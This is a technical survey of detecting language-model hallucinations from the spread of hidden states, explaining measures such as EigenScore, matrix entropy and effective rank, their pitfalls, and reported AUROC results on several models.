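# Spread of Internal Representations as a Signal of Language Model Errors

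## Hidden states and how their spread is measured

A large language model continues text by computing a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picking one, appending it and repeating the process. The result is usually fluent but sometimes wrong. Researchers call output a *hallucination* when it is false or unsupported by the evidence they judge it against. Some tools for detecting hallucinations look up documents, while others ask the model the same question several times or inspect the probabilities it gave to its own words. Another group of tools analyzes the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce those words. Many of these tools assume that the numbers, treated as points in space, lie close together when the model answers correctly and scatter when it fabricates an answer.

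Testing the idea requires access to a model's hidden states, which companies that sell a model through a website or programming interface rarely give. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from models whose weights anyone can download, many of which have around 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

### From text to points

Before a model processes a sentence, software splits it into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list it received. A *hidden state* is the list for one token after one layer. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, write the step as $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$, where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer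 $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ computes the update. Part of that computation, attention, mixes in information from earlier tokens.

*Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (Duan, Yang and Tam, 2024) studied Llama 2, a model family from Meta. The 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, and the 13-billion-parameter version has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each. A ten-token answer from the smaller model produces 320 hidden states, or about 1.3 million numbers.

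Two coordinates locate a point on a map, and three locate a point in a room. In the same way, a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The distance between two hidden states of the same size is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates, just as it is for points on a map. A hidden state is also an arrow from the origin to its point, with a length and a direction. Some measures of spread use the positions of the points, and others use the directions of the arrows.

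*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) arranges all the hidden states of one answer in a block whose three axes are layer, token position and coordinate. A slice at one layer is a cloud of points, one for each token, while a slice at one token has a point for each layer. Answers to the same question differ in length, so their blocks differ in size, and comparing them requires reducing each block to a single point.

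*INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this by keeping only the hidden state of the answer's last token at the middle layer. Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so no other position has information about the whole answer. A common alternative is to average over all the tokens. Some studies don't use hidden states and instead run the finished text through a *sentence encoder*, a separate and much smaller model that turns a sentence into one vector. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (Ricco, Onofri and colleagues, 2026) does this with vectors of 384 numbers. These vectors are computed from the text alone, so results with them are only indirect evidence about the answering model's hidden states.

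### One claim, five clouds

Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* that a model's hidden states move in a tight, consistent direction when it retrieves a fact it has encoded well, and wander when it lacks the fact. In their example, a model asked for an obscure person's birth year may confidently produce a four-digit number while its hidden states drift through neighbouring concepts without settling on a specific memory.

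Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, propose a possible mechanism. If a text contains a false claim and the model has information that conflicts with it, the hidden states may have to represent both the asserted content and traces of counter-evidence or doubt. Those traces would take up directions that a well-supported text leaves empty. Raimondi and colleagues note that this account does not apply when the model has no information against the claim, because there is then no conflict to measure.

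Ricco and colleagues make a similar claim, that correct answers cluster more tightly than hallucinated ones, but they measure the spread between answers. They sampled 150 answers to each prompt and treated each answer as a point, whereas Medina and Raimondi, with their colleagues, measure the spread of tokens inside one text. The two measures need not agree. If a model gives the same wrong birth year every time, which is a *self-consistent error*, its repeated answers lie very close together, but the tokens inside each answer may be as spread out as usual.

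A third choice of points gives the opposite result. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) put thousands of factual questions to Llama 3 and recorded the hidden state at the position where each answer begins. At layer 25, the states for correct answers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 with one another. (Cosine similarity, defined below, is 1 for arrows pointing the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.) The states for fabricated answers with little connection to the person or thing in the question averaged about 0.5, so they formed the tighter group. Cheang and colleagues' explanation is that a fact about one person pulls the state in a direction specific to that person, so states for different people move apart. If the model has little information about the person, the wording shared by all the prompts dominates the state, and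 the states stay together.

Researchers who measure the same set of points can still disagree about whether wrong answers are more or less spread out. In *D2HScore*, Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measure the tokens of one answer, as Raimondi and colleagues do, but expect hallucinated answers to be more tightly clustered. They also follow an answer's most important tokens from layer to layer and take large movement as a sign of a faithful answer. The claim that correct answers are coherent is therefore testable only once it specifies which points are meant, and there are five common choices.

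| Point cloud | What one point is | What low spread shows | How it can arise without truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers to one question | One sampled answer | The answers resemble each other | The model repeats the same mistake |
| Tokens of one answer | One token at a fixed layer | The tokens share a few directions | The text is short or repetitive |
| One answer's states across layers | The answer, or one of its tokens, after one layer | Successive layers change the state little | The token plays a fixed role whatever the text |
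| One state against stored examples | A new answer, next to answers with known labels | The new answer resembles the stored ones | It shares a topic or a phrasing with them |
| Answers to many different questions | One answer per question | The model processes the questions alike | The prompts share a template |

Only the fourth cloud needs examples already marked as correct or wrong. Ricco and colleagues use 30 to 50 marked answers to sort the remaining answers to the same prompt. With the other four clouds, a detector can compute its score without marked examples, which makes it a *label-free method*, although choosing a layer or a cut-off often involves labels. For all five, *coherence* means low spread of the stated cloud and *fragmentation* means high spread, and neither term implies that the answer is true or false.

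### Six ways to put a number on spread

Take a cloud of $m$ vectors $h_1,\dots,h_m$, each with $d$ coordinates. The most direct measure finds the centre of the cloud and averages the distances to it:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert h_i-c\rVert ,\qquad c=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}h_i .$$

Ding and colleagues apply this formula to the tokens of an answer at each layer and then average over the layers. Ricco and colleagues instead look at the distance between every pair of points. They compare the whole distribution of those distances, and its average is the mean pairwise distance:

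$$\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert .$$

Cosine similarity drops length and keeps only the angle between two arrows:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $u\cdot v$ is the inner product, the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products. A value of −1 means opposite directions. High average cosine means low spread. For vectors of length one, cosine and distance contain the same information, because $\lVert u-v\rVert^2=2-2\cos(u,v)$.

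The remaining measures start from the *Gram matrix* $G$, which contains the inner product of every pair of vectors in the cloud, $G_{ij}=h_i\cdot h_j$. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge\lambda_m$ show how the total squared length of the vectors is divided among perpendicular directions. The first direction accounts for as much of the total as any single direction can, the second accounts for as much as possible of the remainder, and so on. A coherent cloud has one or two large eigenvalues and many tiny ones, while a fragmented cloud has many of similar size. The size of the matrix depends only on the number of tokens, so a 50-token answer gives a matrix with 50 rows and 50 columns even if each hidden state has thousands of coordinates.

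Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, set two summaries of these eigenvalues side by side. One is the *log-determinant*, the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, which they divide by the number of tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m}\log\det G=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\lambda_i .$$

The determinant is the square of the volume of the slanted box that has the vectors as its edges. Vectors that nearly line up make a flat box with almost no volume. The other summary is *matrix entropy*, which scales the eigenvalues to sum to one and takes their Shannon entropy:

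$$-(p_1\log p_1+\dots+p_m\log p_m),\qquad\text{where}\quad p_i=\lambda_i/(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_m).$$

This entropy is zero when all the spread lies along a single direction and largest when the spread is equal in all directions. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) raises $e$ to the power of the same kind of entropy to get an *effective rank*, which can be read as the number of directions the cloud uses. *Layer by Layer* (2025) describes matrix entropy as part of a family with an adjustable order, and the Shannon version has order one. Medina and colleagues use order two, which is minus the logarithm of $p_1^2+\dots+p_m^2$. They can compute it from the entries of the Gram matrix without finding its eigenvalues.

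Raimondi and colleagues simply count. They take the singular values $\sigma_i=\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ and ask how many satisfy

$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_i}\le\tau$$

for a chosen tolerance $\tau$ greater than one. The count is the number of directions that stay within a factor $\tau$ of the strongest.

### Two vectors, worked through

Two unit vectors are enough to show how these measures behave. If their cosine is $c$, their Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal and $c$ elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are $1+c$ and $1-c$ and its determinant is $1-c^2$. The table compares a tight pair with a looser one, using natural logarithms.

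| Measure | Cosine 0.99 | Cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the two points | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Mean distance to the centre | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Gram eigenvalues | 1.99 and 0.01 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| Determinant | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Log-determinant | −3.92 | −0.29 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Effective rank | 1.03 | 1.75 |
| Count of singular values, τ = 10 | 1 | 2 |

When two vectors have a cosine of 0.99, the eigenvalues sum to 2, and their shares of that sum are 0.995 and 0.005. The entropy is therefore $-0.995\log 0.995-0.005\log 0.005$, or about 0.03. The maximum for two vectors is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

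All the measures rank the two pairs in the same order, but the choice between them matters because they respond differently to near-duplicate tokens. If the tight pair moves closer still, to a cosine of 0.999, the entropy, already almost zero, falls by less than 0.03, while the log-determinant drops from −3.92 to −6.22. A logarithm falls steeply as its argument approaches zero, so the log-determinant depends heavily on the smallest eigenvalues, and two near-duplicate tokens can sharply lower the score of a whole answer. Entropy depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues' share of the total.

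Flipping one arrow of the tight pair changes the cosine to −0.99. The points then lie almost as far apart as two unit vectors can, and both distance measures reflect this. But the eigenvalues are still 1.99 and 0.01, since $1-c^2$ does not depend on the sign of $c$. The determinant, the entropy and the count are therefore the same for two nearly opposite vectors as for two nearly identical ones. This may matter little in practice for raw hidden states. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) finds that the vectors models assign to tokens before the first layer mostly have positive cosines with one another, and almost never strongly negative ones.

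Distance measures can also fail to distinguish answers that split into two opposed groups from answers that point in many directions. *Distance Is All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2025) considers ten answer vectors of length one that form two opposed groups. Their centre falls near the origin, and their average squared distance to it cannot exceed 1. Ten answers that point in ten balanced directions reach the same maximum. The paper instead adds up the absolute differences in each coordinate. This sum keeps growing after the squared version reaches its limit, but it depends on which axes the encoder uses.

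### What moves the scores besides spread

Doubling the length of every vector in a cloud doubles both distance measures and raises the log-determinant per vector by $2\log 2$, about 1.39, but leaves cosine, matrix entropy and the count unchanged. Length can affect the log-determinant more than the angles do. Two vectors at cosine 0.99, each 2.5 units long, have a determinant of 0.78, more than the 0.75 of the loose pair at unit length. A detector that relies on distance or volume may therefore respond to the size of the hidden states as much as to their arrangement, unless it first scales them all to length one, as Nguyen and colleagues do with their answer vectors.

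Lengthening only one vector changes every measure except cosine. If one vector in the loose pair becomes ten times as long, the determinant rises from 0.75 to 75. The entropy falls from 0.56 to 0.04, because the long vector now accounts for nearly all the squared length, and the count at τ = 10 falls from 2 to 1. The same change therefore counts as fragmentation under the log-determinant and as coherence under the entropy. The next section shows that such a case is plausible.

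The number of points also affects these measures. The two mean distances are fairly stable as a cloud grows, but a *sum* of distances, such as the score of Nguyen and colleagues, is comparable only between clouds of equal size. Matrix entropy has a maximum of $\log m$, which is 3.0 for a 20-token answer and 5.3 for a 200-token answer, so longer answers tend to score higher whatever they contain. Medina and colleagues divide by this maximum to put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The count also cannot exceed the number of tokens, and Raimondi and colleagues suggest calibrating it separately for texts of different lengths. With the log-determinant, longer answers can instead score lower. Each additional vector multiplies the determinant by its squared distance from the space spanned by the earlier vectors. A repetitive text adds vectors that lie almost inside that space, which lowers its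 average.

*Centring* means subtracting the centre from every vector before computing anything. It leaves the distances between vectors unchanged but makes a large difference to cosines and to everything built on the Gram matrix. In an uncentred cloud, the biggest eigenvalue often reflects the cloud's distance from the origin rather than its spread, and that distance varies between models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) measured the average cosine between the last hidden states of different prompts and found about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models but about 0.8 in Pythia. Ten unit vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.2 have a matrix entropy of 2.17, compared with 0.87 when the cosines are 0.8, so a cut-off tuned on one model would be useless on another.

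However, centring removes one direction from the cloud, so one eigenvalue becomes exactly zero and the log-determinant becomes minus infinity. In the two-vector example, centring turns both pairs into two opposite arrows with an entropy of zero, so the entropy no longer distinguishes them. Chen and colleagues avoid infinities in their detector, EigenScore, by adding 0.001 to every eigenvalue. The centring step in their formula subtracts from each answer's vector the mean of that vector's own coordinates, which leaves most of the offset that the answers share. Raimondi and colleagues leave their hidden states uncentred.

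### When a few coordinates decide the distance

In purely random vectors with thousands of coordinates, an oddity in any one coordinate averages out. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is close to zero, with a typical deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016. Any two such vectors are nearly at right angles, and all pairs are almost equally far apart, so even a small systematic difference would be easy to see.

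Hidden states differ from random vectors in that a few coordinates can dominate the similarity between them. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split cosine similarity into the contribution of each coordinate, $u_iv_i/(\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert)$, and averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. They used four language models of the time, each with 768-coordinate hidden states. In two late layers of one model, XLNet, a single coordinate supplied over 99% of the average cosine. In XLNet's final layer, that coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation below 1. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted it and recomputed the cosines, the new values explained less than 3% of the variation in the old ones, so which tokens counted as close had depended almost entirely on that coordinate. They reached similar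 conclusions for Euclidean distance, so switching to that measure does not solve the problem. The dominant coordinates were also not the ones that mattered most to the model's predictions.

Larger and newer models have an extreme version of this. In hidden states of Llama 2 where the median magnitude was 0.2, Sun and colleagues found single numbers near 2,600, which they call *massive activations*. In the 7-billion-parameter model, at most four of some 40,000 numbers are massive activations, and they appear at the opening token and at the first full stop or line break. Because squared distance squares each difference, one such number can dominate it. If two hidden states differ by 2,600 in one coordinate and by 0.4 in each of the other 4,095, the first coordinate adds 6.76 million to the squared distance and the others add a total of 655.

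The model's accuracy depends on these numbers, but they contain almost no information about the input text. When Sun and colleagues set all four to zero, average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from 69% to 37%. Accuracy did not change when they instead replaced each number with its average over many other texts. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, a more recent model, once such a token has taken on its massive activation, its hidden state also keeps nearly the same length and direction across inputs and through the middle layers. The token's spread across layers will therefore be very low for true and false answers alike.

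Averaging over tokens spreads the problem to the whole text. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in an early round of debugging, averaged hidden states gave a cosine of about 1.000 for practically any two words, including random pairs, because one early token dominated every average. Leaving out the first position fixed this. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardisation, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate varies on the same scale. Scaling vectors to unit length does not help, since it shrinks the large coordinate and the small ones by the same factor. A study of spread that includes the first token and does not standardise may be measuring a constant.

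### Scoring a detector, and supplying the answer

Most researchers measure how well a spread score catches errors with the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on where they put the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose two wrong answers have spreads of 0.9 and 0.6, and three correct ones have spreads of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong answer has the higher spread in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

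An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank responses in the reverse of the expected order, and a value far below 0.5 is as informative as one far above it. Yeats and colleagues made incoherent responses to arithmetic questions by repeating the answer several times with a different number each time. The log-determinant per token had an AUROC of 0.00 on these in every layer they examined, so practically every incoherent response scored lower than the correct ones. Matrix entropy had an AUROC of 0.99 on the same responses. Length and repetition plausibly explain the difference, because the added text raises the maximum possible entropy while near-duplicate tokens shrink the volume that the log-determinant measures. This explanation fits the results for arithmetic responses that Yeats and colleagues cut off early, where the log-determinant had an AUROC of 0.99 and entropy had 0.00.

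Two reporting practices can mislead readers. When a score is meant to rise with correctness, authors reverse the definition of AUROC. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), for example, counts how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one. Many papers also compute the AUROC at every layer and report the best, which makes the detector look better than it is unless they chose the layer on separate data. Yeats and colleagues and Raimondi and colleagues both report best layers, and Raimondi and colleagues say that a detector used in practice should have its layer fixed beforehand.

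In the arithmetic test, Yeats and colleagues wrote the responses from a template instead of having the model generate them. They fed each question and response to the model together and recorded the hidden states as it processed the text. Running a model over supplied text in this way is called *teacher forcing*. Duan and colleagues use it to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. They ask what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds, and supply "Nothing happens" in one run and "You grow watermelons in your stomach" in the other. The question is identical in both runs, so any difference between the final hidden states must come from the answers.

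A hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position, so the calculation is the same whether the model or a researcher chose them. Researchers often run a single pass over a prompt and an existing response for convenience, and *PARALLAX* (2026), a comparison of twenty detection methods, collects its hidden states that way. However, teacher forcing does change which texts are studied. A researcher can supply a wrong answer that the model would almost never have written, such as the one about watermelons, and the hidden states may then reflect how surprising the text is. A detector that does well on such answers can still miss the mistakes in text the model generates itself, because those mistakes are likely according to the model's own predictions.

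## Spread across repeated answers to the same question

Software that runs a language model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. The answers agree when the model has learned the answer well, because most of the probability falls on it, and vary when the model is guessing, because the probability is spread over several plausible answers. Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, describe this as the intuition behind SelfCheckGPT, an earlier detector that compares the texts of the answers. Detectors that use hidden states also assume that answers with different meanings leave the model in different states, so the states should be more spread out when the model is guessing.

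Agreement falls quickly as the probabilities become more even. If the most likely answer has a probability of 0.99, ten samples all give that answer about 90% of the time. This drops to about 35% at a probability of 0.9, and about 0.1% at 0.5.

These figures also depend on the *temperature*, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software picks a token. A temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the more likely answer rises to 0.99, and ten samples all give that answer 88% of the time. At temperature 2, it falls to 0.75, and all ten give that answer only 6% of the time. Temperature can therefore change how confident the same model appears about the same fact, so spread is comparable between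 questions only at a fixed temperature.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, give a more formal argument for taking many samples. They split the variance of a hidden state into two parts. One comes from the random choice of tokens, with the model's weights held fixed. The other comes from uncertainty about what the weights should be, which represents missing knowledge. They argue that the first part can be large enough to hide the second within a single answer, so a detector needs several answers to find the second part.

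However, a model in use has only one set of weights, so repeated samples differ only through the first part. To infer that the model lacks the fact because its answers disagree, one must also assume that missing knowledge leaves the probabilities flat. This inference can fail because a well-informed model gives varied answers when several are correct, and because a misinformed model can make a self-consistent error, repeating the same wrong answer across samples.

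### EigenScore, step by step

Chen and colleagues, at Alibaba Cloud, turned the sampling argument into a score in five steps:

1. Sample $K$ answers to the question. Their main experiments use $K=10$ and a temperature of 0.5, and allow only the five likeliest tokens at each position.
2. For each answer, record the hidden state of the last token at the middle layer. Call these vectors $z_1,\dots,z_K$ and make them the columns of a matrix $Z$.
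3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own coordinates, then take the inner product of every pair. This gives a $K\times K$ matrix, $\Sigma$.
4. Add $\alpha=0.001$ to each entry on the diagonal, which adds 0.001 to every eigenvalue.
5. Average the natural logarithms of the eigenvalues.

In symbols,

$$E=\frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma+\alpha I_K)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i,\qquad \Sigma=Z^{\top}J_dZ,\qquad J_d=I_d-\frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top},$$

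where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues after step 4. This is the log-determinant per vector, with a floor under the eigenvalues. A high score means scattered answers, and the detector flags the question as a likely hallucination. Nearly all the cost lies in generating the answers. Chen and colleagues put the rest of the calculation at 0.06 seconds per question.

They call $\Sigma$ a covariance matrix and interpret the score as a *differential entropy*, the counterpart of Shannon entropy for continuous quantities. For a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions with covariance matrix $C$, the differential entropy is

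$$\frac{1}{2}\log\det C+\frac{d}{2}(\log 2\pi+1),$$

so a larger determinant does mean more entropy. But a covariance matrix describes how samples deviate from their common mean, and step 3 leaves most of that mean in place. This is more than a slip in the printed formula. An independent implementation, LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.eigenscore*, builds its centring matrix over the coordinates too.

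EigenScore is better understood as the volume the answers span, on a logarithmic scale, than as their entropy. Ten identical answers have zero covariance, yet $\Sigma$ gives them one large eigenvalue, equal to the sum of their vectors' squared lengths. Subtracting the common mean wouldn't fully justify the entropy interpretation, because ten points vary around their mean in at most nine directions. Without the added constant, a Gaussian fitted to them in 4,096 dimensions would have an entropy of minus infinity.

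The mistake has little effect on how the score ranks questions, because centring on the common mean would lower every question's score by roughly the same amount. Centring removes one direction from each set of answer vectors. For unit vectors, it would lower the score of ten identical answers from −5.99 to −6.91, and that of ten answers at right angles to each other from about 0 to −0.69.

### What the score counts

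Suppose that each distinct answer has a hidden state of length one, at right angles to those of the other answers, and that repeats of an answer share the same state. (Assume too that the coordinates of each vector average zero, so that step 3 changes nothing.) If all ten answers agree, the eigenvalues are 10.001 and nine copies of 0.001, which gives

$$\frac{\log 10.001+9\log 0.001}{10}=\frac{2.30-62.17}{10}=-5.99 .$$

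If nine answers agree and one differs, the eigenvalues are 9.001, 1.001 and eight copies of 0.001. The table compares the resulting scores with two other measures of the same cloud.

| Ten answers | EigenScore | Semantic entropy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | −5.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Nine and one | −5.31 | 0.33 | 1.75 |
| Five and five | −5.20 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| Eight, one and one | −4.63 | 0.64 | 2.63 |
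| All different | 0.00 | 2.30 | 10.00 |

*Semantic entropy*, which Lorenz Kuhn, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed, sorts the answers by meaning and ignores hidden states. A separate classifier, trained on *natural language inference* (judging whether one sentence follows from another), puts two answers in the same group if each follows from the other. One version weights the groups by the model's own probabilities. The simpler version, as *HalluScan* (2026) sets it out, uses the share of answers in each group, $p_k=|C_k|/K$, and computes

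$$-\sum_k p_k\log p_k .$$

The entropy doubles between a nine-to-one split and an even one, while EigenScore rises by only 0.10, because EigenScore depends mostly on the number of distinct answers. Each direction that the answers leave unused contributes $\log 0.001 \approx -6.9$ to the sum. A new distinct answer replaces one of these terms with a value close to zero, which raises the average by about 0.7. The number of times the model repeats each answer affects the score only through the logarithm of the group sizes, which barely changes the total.

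EigenScore and semantic entropy can rank two questions in opposite orders. Ten answers split eight-one-one score well above ten split five-five on EigenScore, but slightly below them on semantic entropy. If the model's probabilities matched its accuracy, the most common answer would be right 80% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, so semantic entropy ranks these two questions better. Wang and colleagues' effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the cloud's singular values, ranks them in the same order as EigenScore, though it separates a nine-one split from a five-five split more clearly than EigenScore does.

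The constant $\alpha$ determines how much an unused direction lowers the score. With $\alpha=0.1$, a new distinct answer would add only about a third as much. The score also depends on the number of samples. Twenty answers split 18 to 2 score −6.04, lower than ten answers in complete agreement. Implementations differ in other ways too. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens, takes the last layer by default and uses base-10 logarithms. A cut-off from one study therefore can't be used in another unless every setting matches.

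### Different words and different facts

Real hidden states are not at right angles when answers differ, nor identical when they agree. Chen and colleagues print the eigenvalues for some questions they put to LLaMA-7B, which show how far the idealised calculation holds. (Their printed scores use base-10 logarithms, so ten identical answers come out at −2.63, or −6.05 in natural logarithms. Their cut-off for these examples is −1.74.)

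The model was asked repeatedly whom the United States won its independence from, and it answered "britain", "england" and "great britain". The average overlap in wording was low enough for a text-based detector to flag the question wrongly. EigenScore was −2.23, safely below the cut-off, because the hidden states of the three names were close together. Chen and colleagues claim this advantage for hidden states over text.

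The same examples also show that a change of wording can raise the score nearly as much as a contradiction. For a question about a good that can replace another good, the model alternated between "substitute" and "a substitute", and the score was −2.40. For another question, in a run with modified activations, nine answers named Freddie Mercury and one named Claire Torry, and the score was −2.38. The scores are so close because the score uses the logarithm of each eigenvalue, so even a small second eigenvalue adds a sizeable amount compared with the floor of 0.001.

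Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that this is the main weakness of the whole family of methods. They divide each detector into two parts, a rule for comparing two answers and a formula that combines the comparisons into one number. Most research has gone into the formula. To test the comparison rules, they assembled sets of 1,000 pairs of answers:

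- For contradictory answers with a shared ending, such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital", the hidden states had an average similarity of 0.87. Hoche and colleagues attribute this to the shared final words, which dominate a state that the model uses to predict the next token.
- A general sentence encoder gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which only the key fact differed.
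- The classifiers behind semantic entropy made the opposite mistake. They gave an average similarity of 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length.

Hoche and colleagues then trained a small encoder to compare answers in light of the question. They trained it on answers by Llama-3.1-8B that another model had marked as correct or incorrect, so the method is no longer strictly label-free. They substituted the encoder into existing detectors and tested six other models, three of which answer questions about images, on three question sets each. The matrix entropy of the answers' cosine similarities, a close relative of EigenScore, had an average AUROC of 0.64 with hidden states, 0.68 with a general sentence encoder and 0.76 with the trained encoder. Semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73 with the trained encoder. Changing how the answers were compared thus moved the results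 by around 0.1, while the two formulas differed by only 0.03 when both used the trained encoder.

### The original tests

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, models from 2022 and 2023. Two of the four question sets, CoQA and SQuAD, supply a passage that contains the answer. The other two, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, require the model to answer from what it learned in training. EigenScore's closest competitor was *lexical similarity*, the average overlap in wording between pairs of answers. The table gives the AUROC of lexical similarity, then that of EigenScore. An answer counts as correct if a sentence encoder scores it as very close to the reference answer.

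| Question set | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.748 → 0.804 | 0.748 → 0.795 | 0.712 → 0.765 |
| SQuAD | 0.749 → 0.815 | 0.774 → 0.838 | 0.728 → 0.817 |
| Natural Questions | 0.738 → 0.765 | 0.749 → 0.782 | 0.715 → 0.779 |
| TriviaQA | 0.826 → 0.827 | 0.829 → 0.830 | 0.782 → 0.803 |

The gain reaches 5.6 points on CoQA and 8.9 on SQuAD, where a point is 0.01 of AUROC. On TriviaQA, the LLaMA models show almost no gain and OPT gains two points. TriviaQA answers are often only one or two words long, so there is less variation in wording for a measure based on hidden states to filter out. For all three models, the best detector on TriviaQA was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no repeated sampling.

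Two details make the gains look larger than they are. The EigenScore figures include feature clipping, an adjustment described below, but the lexical similarity figures do not. On CoQA with LLaMA-7B, the 5.6-point gap shrinks to 4.5 points if neither method uses clipping and to 3.8 if both do. The gap also depends on how strictly the researchers mark answers. When Chen and colleagues marked the same answers by word overlap with the reference answer, EigenScore led by 0.6 points under a lenient threshold and by 4.2 under a strict one.

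They also varied the number of samples and found that detection on Natural Questions improved up to about 15 samples, then levelled off. Simple probability explains much of this, since an alternative answer with a probability of 0.1 appears at least once in 41% of batches of five, 65% of batches of ten and 88% of batches of twenty. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with Llama 2, where EigenScore's average AUROC rose from 0.762 with ten answers to 0.781 with twenty.

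Temperature mattered more. In Chen and colleagues' tests, detectors that compare answers got much worse above a temperature of 1. Wang and colleagues found that detection with Mistral-7B got worse at both low and high temperatures. The highest average AUROC among their versions of effective rank was about 0.78 at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, but 0.68 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 2. Very low temperatures make a model repeat the same answer even when it is guessing, while very high temperatures make its answers vary even on questions it can answer correctly.

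The evidence on layers is less consistent. Chen and colleagues got their best results near the middle of the network and clearly worse ones from the first and last layers. But Wang and colleagues, using effective rank on Llama 2, found almost no difference between the middle layer (0.764) and the last (0.763). Chen and colleagues also found the last token more useful than an average over tokens.

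Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that EigenScore beats semantic entropy on CoQA by 6 to 9 points, but they took the semantic entropy figures from another paper instead of running the method themselves. Wang and colleagues ran both methods on three models and four question sets, with ten answers per question.

| Average AUROC | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.762 | 0.752 | 0.771 |
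| Semantic entropy | 0.759 | 0.750 | 0.774 |
| Semantic entropy, by group size only | 0.759 | 0.747 | 0.775 |
| Effective rank | 0.764 | 0.755 | 0.777 |

The differences are too small to show which score is better. Although the two scores treat a nine-to-one split very differently, they usually rise together, because flatter probabilities tend to produce both more distinct answers and a more even split. EigenScore's clearest advantage in this comparison is speed. It took 9.5 seconds per question, including generating the answers, against 11.7 for semantic entropy, which runs a second model to compare the answers. Retests on newer models have been less favourable to EigenScore, and Gupta and colleagues found that it did worse than SelfCheckGPT's best variant in four of six settings.

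### Feature clipping

A score that depends on disagreement cannot detect an error that the model repeats. LLaMA-7B correctly answered "electors" all ten times when asked which princes chose the Holy Roman Emperor. It wrongly named the Detroit Red Wings every time when asked who had won the most Stanley Cups. Both questions received the same score, −2.63.

Chen and colleagues responded by changing how the model generates its answers. They observed that hidden states in the second-to-last layer contain many extreme values, and suspected that these make the model overconfident. Their method, *feature clipping*, keeps a running store of 3,000 recent token states. For each coordinate, it sets limits that exclude the top and bottom 0.2% of stored values, and moves any value outside those limits to the nearest one. This should flatten the model's probabilities, and the model may then give other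 answers in place of one it had repeated without good grounds.

Clipping had a small effect on detection. The largest gain was 1.8 points of AUROC, for lexical similarity on CoQA, and EigenScore gained between 0.6 and 1.2 points. When the clipping limits were computed from the current question alone, EigenScore's AUROC on CoQA fell to 0.781, from 0.793 without clipping.

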